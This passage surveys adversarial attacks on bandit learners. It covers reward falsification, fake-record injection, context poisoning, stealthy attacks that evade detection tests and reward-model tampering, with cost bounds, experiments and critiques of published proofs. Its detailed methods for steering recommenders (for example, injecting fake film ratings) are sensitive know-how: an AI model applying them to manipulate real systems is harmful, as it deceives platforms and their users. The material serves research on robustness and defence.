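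*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* begins with an attacker that knows every arm's average reward. Suppose the best arm averages 0.9 and the target 0.5, and the victim runs UCB for a million rounds. By the earlier limit, UCB picks an arm that looks worse by $\varepsilon$ at most $8 \ln T/\varepsilon^2$ times:

| Best arm lowered to | Apparent gap | Most picks of the best arm | Change per pick | Attack cost, at most |
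|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 11,050 | 0.5 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 690 | 0.8 | 550 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 440 | 0.9 | 400 |

When the attacker falsifies each reward by a larger amount, the total change to the rewards is smaller because the victim gives up on the arm after fewer false rewards. In every case the victim loses about 400,000 in true reward. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a total change of more than 400,000, because the attacker would have to add over 0.4 in nearly every round.

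These false rewards may be impossible to deliver. If a reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, subtracting 0.8 produces 0.2 and −0.8, which no website would record. The attacker could instead erase eight clicks out of nine, which lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.1 at the same average cost. But if the target's click rate were 0.02, the attacker could make the other arm look only 0.02 worse than the target, and the bound on the cost would rise to about 250,000.

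### What the attacker has to learn

A real attacker doesn't know each arm's average reward, but it can estimate it because it sees which arm the victim picks and the true reward. It doesn't need to explore on its own, because the victim tries the arms.

The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* uses confidence bounds with the margin

$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 K n^2}{3\delta}},$$

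where $n$ is the number of times the victim has picked an arm, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. Against an $\varepsilon$-greedy victim, it waits until the victim picks a non-target arm. It then lowers that reward just enough to bring the arm's average, past lies included, to $2\beta$ below the target's. The margin is doubled because the target's average may be $\beta$ too high now and $\beta$ too low later. The target then keeps the best record in every round in which the victim isn't exploring.

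The attacker can't prevent the exploration itself. If the victim explores with a probability that falls as $1/t$, its picks of other arms grow as $\log T$, and the attack cost is of order

$$\sum_a \Delta_a \log T + \sigma K \sqrt{\log T},$$

up to smaller factors, where $\Delta_a$ is the amount by which arm $a$ truly beats the target. The first term is the cost for an attacker that knows the averages, and the second is what learning adds. In a simulation with two arms 0.1 apart, the victim picked the worse arm in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it.

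UCB also gives every arm a bonus for uncertainty, so the attacker has to push the non-target arms down by a further margin $\Delta_0$. The victim then picks each non-target arm at most $2 + 9\sigma^2 \ln T/\Delta_0^2$ times. With $\Delta_0$ about as large as $\sigma$, the extra term is of order $\sigma K \log T$. Over ten million rounds, a UCB victim picked the target 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it.

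### An attack that ignores the algorithm

Both of those attacks are designed for a known algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proposed one for a victim whose algorithm the attacker doesn't know. Whenever the victim picks a non-target arm $a$, the attacker subtracts an upper confidence bound on that arm's advantage over the target:

$$\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_{\text{target}} + \beta(N_a) + \beta(N_{\text{target}}),$$

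where $\hat\mu$ is an average of true rewards and $N$ a number of picks. If this figure is negative, it does nothing. Their theorem covers any victim with logarithmic regret and puts the attack cost at order $\sum_a (\Delta_a + 4\beta(1)) \log T$. With two arms, noise of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, $4\beta(1)$ is about 1.25. For a gap of 1, learning would therefore slightly more than double the bound.

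The logarithmic bound fails for UCB, however. A victim's logarithmic regret depends on fixed gaps between the arms, but this attack pushes an arm's average below the target's only by about a margin that shrinks with every pick. After $n$ picks, for large $n$, the arm's corrupted average is about $4\sigma\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ below the target's. The victim's version of UCB adds a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ in round $t$, so it keeps returning to the arm until $\ln n$ reaches about $\tfrac{9}{16}\ln t$. Its picks of the arm therefore grow roughly as $T^{9/16}$. Going from a million rounds to a trillion would multiply the total change the attacker makes to the rewards by about 2,400, whereas logarithmic growth would only double it.

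The attack still succeeds because $T^{9/16}$ is sublinear, and subtracting a small extra constant each time would restore the logarithmic rate against UCB. In Liu and Shroff's simulations of 100,000 rounds, their attack changed the rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised attack did against $\varepsilon$-greedy, and by much more against UCB.

### One enormous lie

The bonus in UCB also makes a far cheaper attack possible. If the victim has picked an arm $n$ times, the attacker must push its average below the target's by at least the bonus, which costs about

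$$n\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{n \ln T}$$

in total. This is lowest when $n = 1$, so the best plan is to ruin the arm the first time the victim tries it.

In the earlier example with $\sigma = 1/2$, the standard value for rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus for an arm tried once never exceeds 5.6 over a million rounds. If the attacker changes the best arm's first reward from 0.9 to about −5.1, the victim won't return to that arm as long as its estimate for the target arm stays near 0.5. The attack changes rewards by a total of about 6 instead of several hundred.

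An attacker that doesn't know how long the victim will run can't choose a single lie that is large enough. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, solves this by making the lies grow geometrically. After the $n$th pick of an arm, the attacker pushes its average at least $3\sigma \times 1.1^n$ below the target's. The bonus grows so slowly that the lies soon outrun it. The victim picks each non-target arm at most 14 times in a million rounds and 18 times in a trillion. The attack cost is of order

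$$K\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sum_a \Delta_a,$$

ignoring factors of $\log\log T$.

Zuo also proves that no attack on UCB can do much better. With two arms, the attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least order $\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. Against $\varepsilon$-greedy, the lower bound is of order $\Delta \log T$, because the victim explores about $\log T$ times regardless of the rewards it has seen, and the attacker has to alter the reward each time. UCB stops trying an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough, and a single false reward can provide that evidence.

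### Redirecting the victim's choices

An attacker that can't change the rewards may still be able to change which arm the environment plays. Liu and Lai measure the size of this attack by the number of rounds it redirects. Whenever the victim picks a non-target arm, the attacker substitutes the worst arm, so every non-target arm seems to give the worst arm's rewards.

The attacker has to find the worst arm, so this time it faces a bandit problem of its own. It runs UCB in reverse, substituting the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound, $\hat\mu_a - \beta(N_a)$, with $\hat\mu_a$ and $N_a$ computed from the arms that the environment actually carried out. Using an arm that isn't the worst makes the victim's records too favourable, so the attacker's exploration leads to extra rounds of attack. The number of times it uses an arm whose average is $d$ above the worst arm's is at most about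 $8\sigma^2/d^2$ times a logarithm.

Liu and Lai tested the attack on UCB over ten million rounds, using ten arms with mean rewards from 0.1 to 1.0, noise of 0.1 and a target arm with a mean reward of 0.2. Their theorem shows that, with probability at least 90%, the attack redirects at most about 27,000 rounds, or 0.3% of the total. If the attacker knew the worst arm in advance, this bound would lose its learning term and fall to about 13,700.

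The attack needs an arm that is worse than the target. If the target is the worst arm, replacing every other arm with it only makes all the arms look equal, so UCB divides its picks among them. Liu and Lai prove that no redirection attack of logarithmic cost can then hold UCB's picks of other arms below order $T^{\alpha}$, for $\alpha$ under $9/(64K)$. With ten arms, this limit on $\alpha$ is only about 0.014, and $T^{0.014}$ is still less than 2 after ten million rounds. The theorem therefore barely constrains attacks of realistic length, and the better reason to expect them to fail is that the arms look equal to UCB.

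### Victims built for changing rewards

The same attack works on EXP3, which, unlike UCB, doesn't rely on fixed reward distributions. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) study victims whose losses lie between 0 and 1 and whose regret grows no faster than $T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 1/2$ for EXP3. The attacker knows this rate but not which algorithm the victim uses, and every false loss must lie between 0 and 1.

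The easy case is when the target arm's loss always stays at least $\rho$ below the maximum of 1. The attacker does not change the target arm's loss and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each pick of another arm then adds at least $\rho$ to the victim's regret, so both the number of such picks and the attack cost are at most of order $T^{\alpha}/\rho$.

If the target's loss can reach 1, the attacker can't always make the other arms look worse, so it also has to lower the target's loss. If it caps that loss in round $t$ at $1 - t^{-\gamma}$, the victim picks other arms about $T^{\alpha + \gamma}$ times, and the attacker lowers the target's losses by up to about $T^{1-\gamma}$ in total. These two quantities are equal when $\gamma = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives a total change to the losses of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ against EXP3.

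Ma and Zhou tested both cases on EXP3 with two arms. In the easy case the target always had a loss of 0.5, in the hard case a loss of 1, and the other arm always had a loss of 0:

| Rounds | Easy case: target picked | Easy case: attack cost | Hard case: attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 2,840 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 18,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 114,000 |

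Without an attack, EXP3 picked the target in 1.5% of a million rounds in the easy case and 0.8% in the hard case. The attack raised the hard-case figure to 92.4%. Over the last tenfold increase in rounds, the total amount of tampering grew by a factor of 4.0 in the easy case and 6.2 in the hard case. This was somewhat faster than the factors of 3.2 and 5.6 predicted by the theory, but still much slower than the growth in rounds.

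Ma and Zhou prove that any attack that works on every victim with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ must, against some of them, change the rewards by a total of at least order $T^{\alpha}$. This lower bound matches the upper bound in the easy case. In the hard case, the lower bound for EXP3 is $T^{1/2}$ and the upper bound is $T^{3/4}$, and they leave open which rate is right.

They also note that such an attack doesn't necessarily raise the victim's regret, as in the earlier case of two almost equally good ads. A learner with guaranteed low regret may therefore still treat equally good options unfairly.

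### An attacker that cannot see the choice

All the attackers so far wait for the victim's pick before they act. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, remove this advantage. Their attacker sets the rewards of all the arms without ever learning which one the victim picked, and every reward stays between 0 and 1. It works in three phases:

1. For $C_1$ rounds, every arm pays 0. All the arms look equally bad, so the victim keeps trying them all and builds up a long bad record for each.
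2. For $C_2$ rounds, the target pays 1 and the other arms still pay 0.
3. The attacker stops.

In one test on UCB, the best arm averaged 0.9 and the target 0.8. The attack had two phases, of 34 and 66 rounds, which together made up 0.2% of the 50,000 rounds. The victim's version of UCB gives an arm with $n$ tries a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$. After the first phase, each arm had about 17 zeros, so the best arm's upper bound was $\sqrt{10.8/17}$, or just under 0.80. The second phase raised the target's average back to about 0.80. The target then looked slightly better than the best arm, and the victim almost never tried the best arm in the remaining rounds.

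The same plan worked on Thompson sampling with 100 corrupted rounds and on $\varepsilon$-greedy with 300. Against UCB and Thompson sampling, the number of corrupted rounds is of order $K \log T/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the target's average reward. The attacker must either know $\mu$ or estimate it from the true rewards during the first phase.

This attack doesn't work on EXP3. Corrupting all the arms in $C$ rounds can add at most $2C$ to EXP3's true regret beyond its usual bound. To make EXP3 nearly always pick the worse of these two arms, whose averages differ by 0.1, the attacker would have to corrupt at least about 2,300 of the 50,000 rounds, and this minimum grows in proportion to $T$. Ma and Zhou's attacker avoids this limit because it acts after the pick. It corrupts the other arms whenever the victim picks them, from the first round to the last, and changes nothing in the many rounds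 when the victim picks the target and the target's loss can stay as it is.

### Fake records with valid rewards

An attacker without access to the reward channel may still be able to add records, as fake customers do when they post reviews. Such an attacker can't report a reward of −5, but it can add many less extreme false rewards instead. Suppose the target arm averages 0.5 and $\sigma = 1/2$. To keep UCB away from a competing arm for a million rounds, the attacker must give that arm enough zeros to keep its bonus below 0.5. That takes about $9\sigma^2 \ln T/0.5^2$, or 124 fake records, if the arm has no genuine ones.

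*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng et al., 2025) studies attacks of this kind on learners already in operation, with limits on when and how often the attacker may inject records. It reports an attack cost of order $K \log T$, about the same as for an attacker that can change rewards freely. The analysis covers algorithms that pick an arm only a limited number of further times while its average reward stays below the leader's, including UCB, Thompson sampling and $\varepsilon$-greedy.

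In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the attacker must add all its false records before the learner starts, so it has to decide how many should give the target arm high rewards and how many should give the other arms low ones. If the target's average reward is well above the lowest possible reward, low rewards for the other arms are enough, and the attack needs on the order of $K \log T$ records. If the target's average is close to the minimum, low rewards can't make the other arms look clearly worse, so the attacker must also add high rewards for the target.

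Suppose the attacker wants to keep the target's average $\rho$ above the minimum, with rewards between 0 and 1. Genuine rewards dilute the fake ones over $T$ rounds, so this takes about $T\rho$ records with the top reward. Each of the $K - 1$ competitors needs about $9\sigma^2 \ln T/\rho^2$ records with the lowest. The total is

$$T\rho + \frac{9\sigma^2 (K-1) \ln T}{\rho^2}.$$

At the minimum, the first term is twice the second. The attacker should therefore use two thirds of its records to praise the target, and the total number of records is of order $T^{2/3}(K \log T)^{1/3}$. The paper proves a matching lower bound for attacks on UCB that make it pick the target in every round. It also shows that any attack using close to the minimum number of records must divide them nearly this way.

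The test used film ratings from MovieLens, and the target was *Glitter*, which only 1.6% of its raters liked. With ten films and a million rounds, the attack made UCB recommend *Glitter* in every round after it started. An attack that only suppressed the other films, and kept acting while UCB ran, left UCB choosing them in nearly half of the rounds.

The number of fake records needed grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, but it is not small. For ten films, a million rounds and $\sigma = 1/2$, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, of which about 82,000 favor the target. The test began with five genuine ratings per film, so a website would have to accept over 100,000 fake ratings alongside 50 real ones and give them all equal weight. The proofs also assume a small log of genuine ratings, and the paper leaves open the effect of a larger one.

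Editing existing records can take much less. Liu and Shroff consider a website that collects clicks during the day and updates its bandit algorithm at night. The attacker edits the stored rewards just before the update, and standard software can find the smallest sufficient edit by solving a convex optimisation problem. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds, with the worst arm as the target, and every attack succeeded. The root sum of squares of the edits was less than 10% of that of the original rewards against $\varepsilon$-greedy, less than 5% against Thompson sampling and less than 2% against UCB.

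The figure for UCB is low partly because an attack counts as successful if the victim would pick the target in just the next round. UCB always picks the arm with the highest upper bound, which tends to keep all the arms' bounds close together, so a small edit is enough to change which one is highest. The experiment doesn't show how long the victim would keep picking the target once it received unaltered rewards.

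### Can the victim notice?

A victim may be able to detect false rewards if the attacker starts after the victim has seen some honest ones, or stops while the victim is still running. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a test for this. After every pick, the victim computes an interval around the chosen arm's average reward so far, with the same margin $\beta(n)$ that the attackers use. If an arm's rewards all come from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true average lies in all of its intervals. If the intervals for some arm have no point in common, the victim concludes that someone has altered that arm's rewards.

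The rewards of the first arm the victim picks are the hardest to falsify unnoticed. The attack on UCB in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* leaves that arm's first reward unaltered, which limits how far later false rewards can lower its average while the intervals still overlap. Wang and colleagues prove that if the first reward exceeds the target's true average by more than $\beta(1)$, an attack on UCB or $\varepsilon$-greedy will almost certainly fail, trigger the test or require a total change to the rewards that grows linearly with the number of rounds. If the first reward is below that threshold, they give an attack that succeeds with a total change that grows only logarithmically, and it triggers the test no more often than unaltered rewards might.

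Whether the attacker can hide therefore depends on luck and on the noise. Suppose the victim tries the 0.9 arm first, the target averages 0.5, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta = 0.05$. With two arms, $\beta(1)$ is about 0.31, so the attacker can stay hidden only if the first reward is below 0.81, which happens in about 19% of runs. With clicks, where $\sigma = 1/2$, $\beta(1)$ is about 1.56. No first reward can exceed the target's average by that much, so the proof doesn't rule out a hidden attack on a website that learns from clicks. However, the hidden attack can't be used there directly, because it relies on rewards far below 0.

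The test can catch attacks that use only valid rewards. Under the same settings, it would detect the 100-round attack of Xu and colleagues on UCB about 50 rounds after the attack ended. The first phase gives the target 17 zeros in a row, which puts the top of its interval at about 0.56. The high rewards meant to promote the target then expose the attack by raising its average. After the victim has picked the target about 130 times, the average is close to 0.80 and the bottom of the interval is above 0.56.

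In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack from *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* with high probability, while the hidden attack ran to the end. Wang and colleagues don't say what the victim should do after an alarm. Resetting its estimates would remove the false rewards already stored, but an attacker that still controlled the reward channel could start again.

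## Can an attacker learn how to alter the inputs of a contextual bandit?

In context poisoning, the attacker falsifies the contexts that the victim, a contextual bandit, sees before it picks an arm. For a restaurant site, the contexts might be data on each visitor and restaurant, which the site uses to learn which restaurants suit which visitors. If $x_{t,a}$ is the context of arm $a$ in round $t$, the arm's average reward is $h(x_{t,a})$ for some function $h$ that the victim has to learn. The reward depends on the true context even when the victim sees a false one.

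A false context can make a bandit choose a worse action now and misjudge its actions later. Suppose a news site chooses between a sports article and a cooking article, and a visitor's interest in each subject equals the chance of a click. A visitor has an interest of 0.8 in sport and 0.3 in cooking, and the attacker swaps the two numbers. The site shows the cooking article and loses 0.5 clicks on average. It also records that a visitor with a cooking interest of 0.8 clicked only 30% of the time, so it will underrate cooking articles for later visitors.

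### Spoiling what the victim learns

Early attacks on contextual bandits altered rewards. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) slightly changed the rewards in a stored log so that the victim would pick a target arm for one context. Garcelon and colleagues describe their attack as the first effective one on contexts.

The victim, LinUCB, assumes that each arm's reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. It estimates the weights by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The attacker knows all the victim's parameters, so it can predict the next pick. If that pick is not a target arm, the attacker multiplies every number in the context by $\alpha = 2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is a known lower limit on the target's average reward.

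Scaling the context doesn't change the current pick, because it scales every arm's estimate and bonus equally. But the victim receives an ordinary reward for a much larger context, so it estimates that the arm's weights are small. With $\nu = 0.4$, the context becomes five times as large, and an arm that averages 0.9 appears to average 0.18. No average reward exceeds 1, so the victim eventually estimates every non-target arm's reward to be at most $\nu/2$ and switches to the target arm.

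The table shows how often victims picked one of the target arms, which made up 30% of all arms, over a million rounds without and with the attack:

| Victim | Synthetic data | Jester (jokes) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

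The proof covers only LinUCB, since the attacker can't predict which arm a victim will choose if it chooses at random. The bound on the total change to the contexts grows as $(\log T)^3$, and it holds only if the true contexts are small enough that the inflated ones stay within the victim's assumed range. With ten arms and $\nu = 0.4$, the bound also includes a factor of 16,000.

Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker that controls a single visitor's device and wants the victim to pick the target for that visitor. This is impossible if, for example, the target's weights are the average of two other arms' weights, because one of those two arms then scores at least as high as the target in every context, true or false. The attack on LinUCB is possible only if some weights that are plausible for the target, given the victim's data, lie outside the convex hull of those plausible for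 the other arms. When the attacker solved the full optimisation problem, LinUCB picked the target for that visitor 88% of the time on synthetic data and nearly always on the other two datasets. The total change to the contexts grew linearly with the number of rounds.

### An attacker that is itself a bandit

Telikani and Gandomi's attack, AdvBandit, uses only the true contexts and the arms the victim picks. It may change each number in a context by at most $\epsilon$, which is 0.3 in the experiments. It tries to push the victim towards the arm that seems worst in the current round, rather than towards a fixed target.

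The attacker begins by fitting a surrogate through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's choices what rewards it seems to expect. The surrogate assumes that the victim picks arm $a$ with probability

$$\hat\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}, \qquad Q(x,a) = \hat h(x,a) + \beta\,\hat\sigma(x,a),$$

where $\hat h$ is the reward the victim seems to expect and $\beta\hat\sigma$ is its bonus for uncertainty. Two small neural networks represent $\hat h$ and $\hat\sigma$. The attacker fits them to the last 400 rounds and refits them every 100 rounds. The fit has a weakness, because the choice probabilities depend only on the sum $Q$. An arm that the victim picks out of curiosity can therefore look like one it values, although the attacker uses $\hat h$ alone to decide which arm is worst.

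To attack, AdvBandit looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\left[-\log \hat\pi(a^\dagger \mid x + \delta)\right] + \lambda_2\,R_{\text{stat}}(\delta) + \lambda_3\,\|\delta - \delta_{\text{prev}}\|^2,$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the arm that seems worst. The first term is small if the surrogate predicts that the victim will pick that arm. $R_{\text{stat}}$ is large if the false context looks statistically unusual, and the last term penalises abrupt differences from the previous change. The attacker finds $\delta$ by following the surrogate's gradient for 100 small steps.

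The three weights $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3)$, each between 0 and 1, are the attacker's arm. GP-UCB, the Gaussian-process rule for continuous settings, chooses them. Its prediction depends on both the weights and a state, which includes how uncertain the victim seems, how much it is likely to rely on the input, how unusual the context already is, how much harm a wrong pick would do and how much time has passed. The attacker can therefore learn to use different weights in different situations. Only the ratios between the weights affect which $\delta$ is best, so $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$ describe the same attack and one of the three dimensions is redundant.

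AdvBandit also has to choose when to attack, because it may attack in only 200 of 5,000 rounds. For each round, it weights the chance of success, the loss from a wrong pick and the victim's likely trust in the input, then uses the lowest of the three as the score. A large possible loss therefore can't make up for a very low chance of success. AdvBandit attacks if the score ranks high enough among those of earlier rounds, which means the top 4% when it has 200 attacks and 5,000 rounds left, or the top 10% when it has 100 attacks and 1,000 rounds left.

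### What the experiments found

Telikani and Gandomi used restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. In each round the victim chose among ten items, one with a reward of 1 and nine with a reward of 0. The item with a reward of 1 was the poorly rated one on Yelp and MovieLens, and the fake article on Disin.

The five victims all learn from contexts, and two of them have defences against corrupted data. The table gives the average weights that AdvBandit used on Yelp and its success rate:

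| Victim | Method | Effect ($\lambda_1$) | Evasion ($\lambda_2$) | Smoothness ($\lambda_3$) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | UCB with a neural network | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | UCB on the network's last layer | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS | Thompson sampling with a neural network | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | Linear UCB with a defence | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 58.2% |
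| R-NeuralUCB | NeuralUCB that discounts suspicious data | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 53.4% |

Defended victims were harder to fool. Telikani and Gandomi also conclude that the attacker learned a different strategy for each kind of victim, favouring effectiveness against undefended ones and evasion against defended ones. The average weights give little support for this, because those for Neural-LinUCB, which has no defence, and RobustBandit, which has one, differ by at most 0.02.

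Against R-NeuralUCB, AdvBandit made the victim choose the attacker's target in a share of 0.47 to 0.55 of rounds, compared with 0.21 to 0.33 for the best rival. These are averages over the three datasets, and the ranges reflect different numbers of allowed attacks. The best rival adapts the attack in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, which originally changed the victim's actions. Other rivals include versions of the attacks by Ma and colleagues, who altered rewards, and Garcelon and colleagues, who scaled contexts. The version of Garcelon's attack tested here instead estimated gradients from 20 queries. The comparison shows that AdvBandit makes better use of small context changes than these adaptations do, but it doesn't rank the original attacks.

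The next table shows what happened on Yelp when Telikani and Gandomi replaced one part of AdvBandit at a time, with R-NeuralUCB as the victim:

| Version of the attack | Victim's regret |
|---|---|
| Full AdvBandit | 673 |
| True rewards instead of the surrogate's estimates | 628 |
| Grid search for the weights | 534 |
| Surrogate that only imitates the victim's choices | 412 |
| Random choice of rounds | 289 |
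| Equal weights throughout | 287 |
| Random weights | 198 |
| Random changes to the context | 134 |

The surrogate, the weights and the choice of rounds all seem to matter a lot. But the result for equal weights is puzzling, because the average weights that AdvBandit learned against this victim, $(0.85, 0.93, 0.92)$, are nearly equal. If learning the weights more than doubled the damage, the benefit must have come from varying them between situations, which the averages don't show.

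The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports several figures for what appears to be the same experiment. With R-NeuralUCB on Yelp and 200 attacks, the victim's regret is 673 in the table above but 616, 573 and 393 elsewhere. AdvBandit causes 1.7 times as much regret as the best rival in one comparison (393 against 231) and 2.9 times as much in another (616 against 211).

The figures for regret and success are also inconsistent. Each wrong pick adds 1 to the regret in these experiments, so 5,000 attacks with a 51% success rate should produce a regret of about 2,550. For an attacker that acts in every round, the paper reports that success rate but a regret of only 721. Regret or success must be measured on some other scale.

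If the figure of 673 is right, most of the victim's regret came from rounds that the attacker did not attack, because wrong picks in the 200 attacked rounds can add at most 200. Ordinary learning can't explain most of the remaining 473, since the victim's total regret was only 134 when the changes were random. The false contexts probably also corrupted what the victim learned, as in the attack on LinUCB.

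### The guarantee on damage

Telikani and Gandomi's theorem on the victim's regret starts from what they call the attackability margin,

$$\alpha_t = \Delta_t - 2L\epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the true difference in average reward between the best arm and the arm the attacker wants the victim to pick, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$, which limits how fast the reward can change with the context. Let $B$ be the number of attacks, $\bar\alpha$ the average of the margins with negative ones counted as zero, $p$ the number of parameters in the surrogate, $W$ the number of recent rounds used to fit it and $I$ the number of rounds between refits. The theorem states that, with high probability,

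$$R_v(T) \ge B\bar\alpha - O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{Bp}{W}}\right) - O\!\left(\sqrt{BI}\right) - O\!\left(\sqrt{T \log T}\right).$$

The proof relies on a lemma that an attack succeeds whenever the margin $\alpha_t$ exceeds the surrogate's error plus the victim's bonus for uncertainty. This condition is the wrong way round, because $\alpha_t$ is the lead that the best arm keeps after the strongest possible attack. Suppose $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best arm averages 0.9 and the target 0.4. Changing the contexts can make the best arm look no worse than 0.8 and the target no better than 0.5, so a victim that has learned $h$ accurately will still prefer the best arm. Yet the margin is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and the round counts as attackable under the lemma.

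Reversing the condition gives a limit on damage. An accurate victim that picks the arm that looks best can lose at most $2L\epsilon$ in an attacked round, because any arm with a larger true gap will still look worse than the best one. In the example, it could lose at most 40 over 200 attacks. Telikani and Gandomi also suggest skipping rounds with a negative margin, but an attack on such a victim could work only in those rounds.

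The theorem can't explain the experiments whatever the value of $L$. In the experiments, a wrong pick has a gap of 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, so the margin is $1 - 0.6L$. If $L$ is below about 1.67, the margin is positive, but a victim that had learned the rewards would resist every attack. Otherwise, the margin is zero or negative, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any damage. The attacks probably worked because the victims were still learning and because a neural network's estimates can change much more sharply than the true rewards, as they do for adversarial images.

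Even with a correct lemma, the bound would be too weak for attacks of this length. With 200 attacks, $B\bar\alpha$ is at most 200, and the three terms subtracted from it are about 72, 141 and 206, ignoring constants, because the surrogate's reward network has 10,433 parameters.

### The guarantee on the attacker's regret

For the attacker's regret over $n$ attacks, Telikani and Gandomi give the bound

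$$R(n) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{n\gamma_n \log n}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{np}{W}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{nI}\right) + n\,\epsilon_{\text{mis}}.$$

The first term is the usual regret from learning with GP-UCB, where $\gamma_n$ is the maximum information gain. The second comes from fitting the surrogate to a limited number of observations, and the third from changes in the victim between refits. In the last term, $\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data because the surrogate can't represent the victim exactly. Telikani and Gandomi acknowledge that this term is linear, but they estimate $\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$ at about 0.02, which adds only 4 to the bound over 200 attacks.

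The second term should also be linear in the number of attacks, $n$. The proof bounds the estimation error in each round by a quantity that depends on $p/W$. If the window always covers 400 rounds, this quantity is the same in round 4,000 as in round 400, so its sum over $n$ attacks is proportional to $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$. Positive and negative errors can't cancel because the proof adds their absolute values. With a fixed window, the published argument therefore doesn't establish sublinear regret, even if the surrogate can represent the victim perfectly.

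A window $W$ that grows over time could fix the result. The paper bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's choice probabilities and the surrogate's by order $\sqrt{p/W}$, which implies an error in the probabilities of order $(p/W)^{1/4}$. If $W$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, these errors add up to order $n^{3/4}$ for a surrogate of fixed size, which is sublinear but weaker than the published rate.

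This repair works only if the victim's behavior stabilizes, so that old observations still describe it. In the experiments, a longer window did not always help. With refits every 200 rounds on Yelp, increasing the window from 400 to 800 rounds lowered the victim's regret from 615 to 505, which Telikani and Gandomi attribute to outdated observations. The theory's estimation bound also requires a very long window, with $W$ at least of order $p \log(K/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the accepted chance of error. For $p = 10{,}433$ parameters, $K = 10$ arms and $\rho = 0.05$, that is about 55,000 rounds, eleven times the length of the experiment.

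The GP-UCB term is sound if the reward from an attack depends smoothly on the state and the weights alone, but it is far too large to explain good results after 200 attacks. With three weights and at least five numbers describing the state, the formula for $\gamma_n$ gives $(\ln 200)^9$, or about 3.3 million, so $\sqrt{n\gamma_n}$ is about 26,000. Regret can't exceed 200 if each attack is worth at most 1. Telikani and Gandomi put the GP-UCB term at about 50.

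Low regret also wouldn't show that the attacker had a good long-term plan. The regret is measured against the best weights in each state that the attack actually reached, so it is a form of contextual regret rather than policy regret. It doesn't count what the attacker loses if conspicuous early attacks lead a defended victim to distrust later inputs.

### Changing the reward model instead

An attacker that can study the victim's data in advance may not need to learn by trial and error. Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, consider a bandit that compares image generators using stored images. Each generator is an arm, and a reward model scores the images. The attacker slightly changes the reward model's weights before the comparison begins, without altering the images or the bandit.

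If the reward is a weighted sum of an image's features, the attacker can write each pick it wants as a set of linear conditions on the change to the weights. It can then find the smallest suitable change by solving a standard optimisation problem. Forcing a complete sequence of picks among $K$ generators over $T$ rounds takes $(T-K)(K-1)$ conditions, and a solution almost always exists if the images have more features than that. With three generators and 100 rounds, 195 features are enough. An attacker that only wants to keep the bandit away from the best generator can add conditions as they become necessary, and in the experiments the number of conditions grew roughly as $\log T$.

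Hosseini and colleagues prove that the size of the change needed to force a whole sequence is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3 \log T \,\log d}{Kd}}$$

for $d$ features, when the original weights have length 1. This falls as images become more detailed, but it is a loose bound. For three arms, 100 rounds and 1,000 features it is about 100, ignoring constants, and it drops below 1 only at about 26 million features. In practice much smaller changes worked. With 1,000 features and 1,000 rounds, a change of about 0.3 was enough to keep even the corruption-resistant algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues away from the best arm.

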